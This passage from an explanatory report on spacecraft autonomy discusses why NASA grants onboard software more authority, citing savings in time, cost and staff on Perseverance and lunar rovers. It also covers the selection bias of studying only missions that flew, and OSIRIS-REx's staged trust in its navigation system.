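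### Saving time and staff

Perseverance's team plans five days a week, so Friday's plan usually covers three sols. The rover could wait safely over the weekend, but self-driving lets it keep moving. Perseverance's fastest 5 km took 31 sols, compared with 96 for Opportunity and 240 for Curiosity. In 2023, JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reported that Perseverance had crossed a boulder field half a kilometer wide in about a third of the time its predecessors would have needed.

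The same motive applies on the Moon, where signal delay hardly matters. *ShadowNav* (2024) describes software for Endurance-A, a proposed lunar rover that would have to cover several kilometers a day and track its position to within 10 meters, even in darkness. If people had to work out its position, the rover would have to stop and wait each time. Lower operating costs were also among the reasons for giving the Gateway's software so much authority.

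Amini and colleagues calculate that NASA's science missions spent $2.4 billion on operations in ten years, so a 20 percent saving would have been worth $480 million. They don't show that autonomy would save that much. A NASA study group led by the astronomer Carl Sagan predicted in 1980 that autonomous mission control could cut operating costs to 1 percent of their 1975 level by 2000, which did not happen.

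A staff shortage can increase the need for onboard authority while also delaying its expansion. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the team that operates Perseverance's wheels, arm and sampling equipment, and because of budget cuts the project replaced only 40 percent of them. A smaller team gains more from a rover that needs fewer plans, but it also has less time to test new functions. Maimone and colleagues say staffing problems were one reason that tests of the 2025 software were still unfinished.

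Automation on Earth can save work without giving a rover more authority. On two drives in December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints that a generative AI program on Earth had planned, and covered 210 and 246 meters. NASA quoted Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the team, as saying that such tools could allow much longer drives with less work for operators.

### The missions that never flew

The missions in the table that made urgent decisions with new software were all ones that people trusted enough to launch. They seem to show that necessity is enough to expand onboard authority, but other missions may have needed just as much authority and never flown because nobody could make them trustworthy.

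Suppose 20 proposed missions need urgent onboard decisions, but reviewers trust the software on only five, and NASA flies only those five. Every mission that flew needed authority and received it, so someone who studied only these flights would conclude that necessity always leads to authority. They would miss the 15 proposals that failed for lack of trust.

Nobody knows how often this happens. VICI and SAGE, two of the Venus landers that lost in NASA competitions, might be examples. To find out, researchers would need the reviewers' assessments, which NASA generally keeps confidential. They would also have to identify missions whose designers removed a difficult decision before submitting a proposal.

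The same problem can make trust seem to expand onboard authority more than it does. Amini and colleagues say competition encourages engineers to propose solutions that have already flown, because reviewers regard them as less risky. New software therefore gets few chances to build a record. A function that performs badly may also be switched off early, so the long records belong mainly to software that worked.

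Changes during a mission are better evidence because the spacecraft has already been selected. When Perseverance's team raised the rover's slope limit or Curiosity's team let AEGIS fire the laser, the rover and its distance from Earth were the same as before, but the team had more evidence about the software.

OSIRIS-REx gives similar evidence about necessity. Its team discovered how rocky Bennu was only after the spacecraft had reached it, too late for reviewers to reject the mission. The team gave the experimental navigation system authority over the touchdown, but only after it had mapped the asteroid for more than a year and rehearsed the approach there twice.
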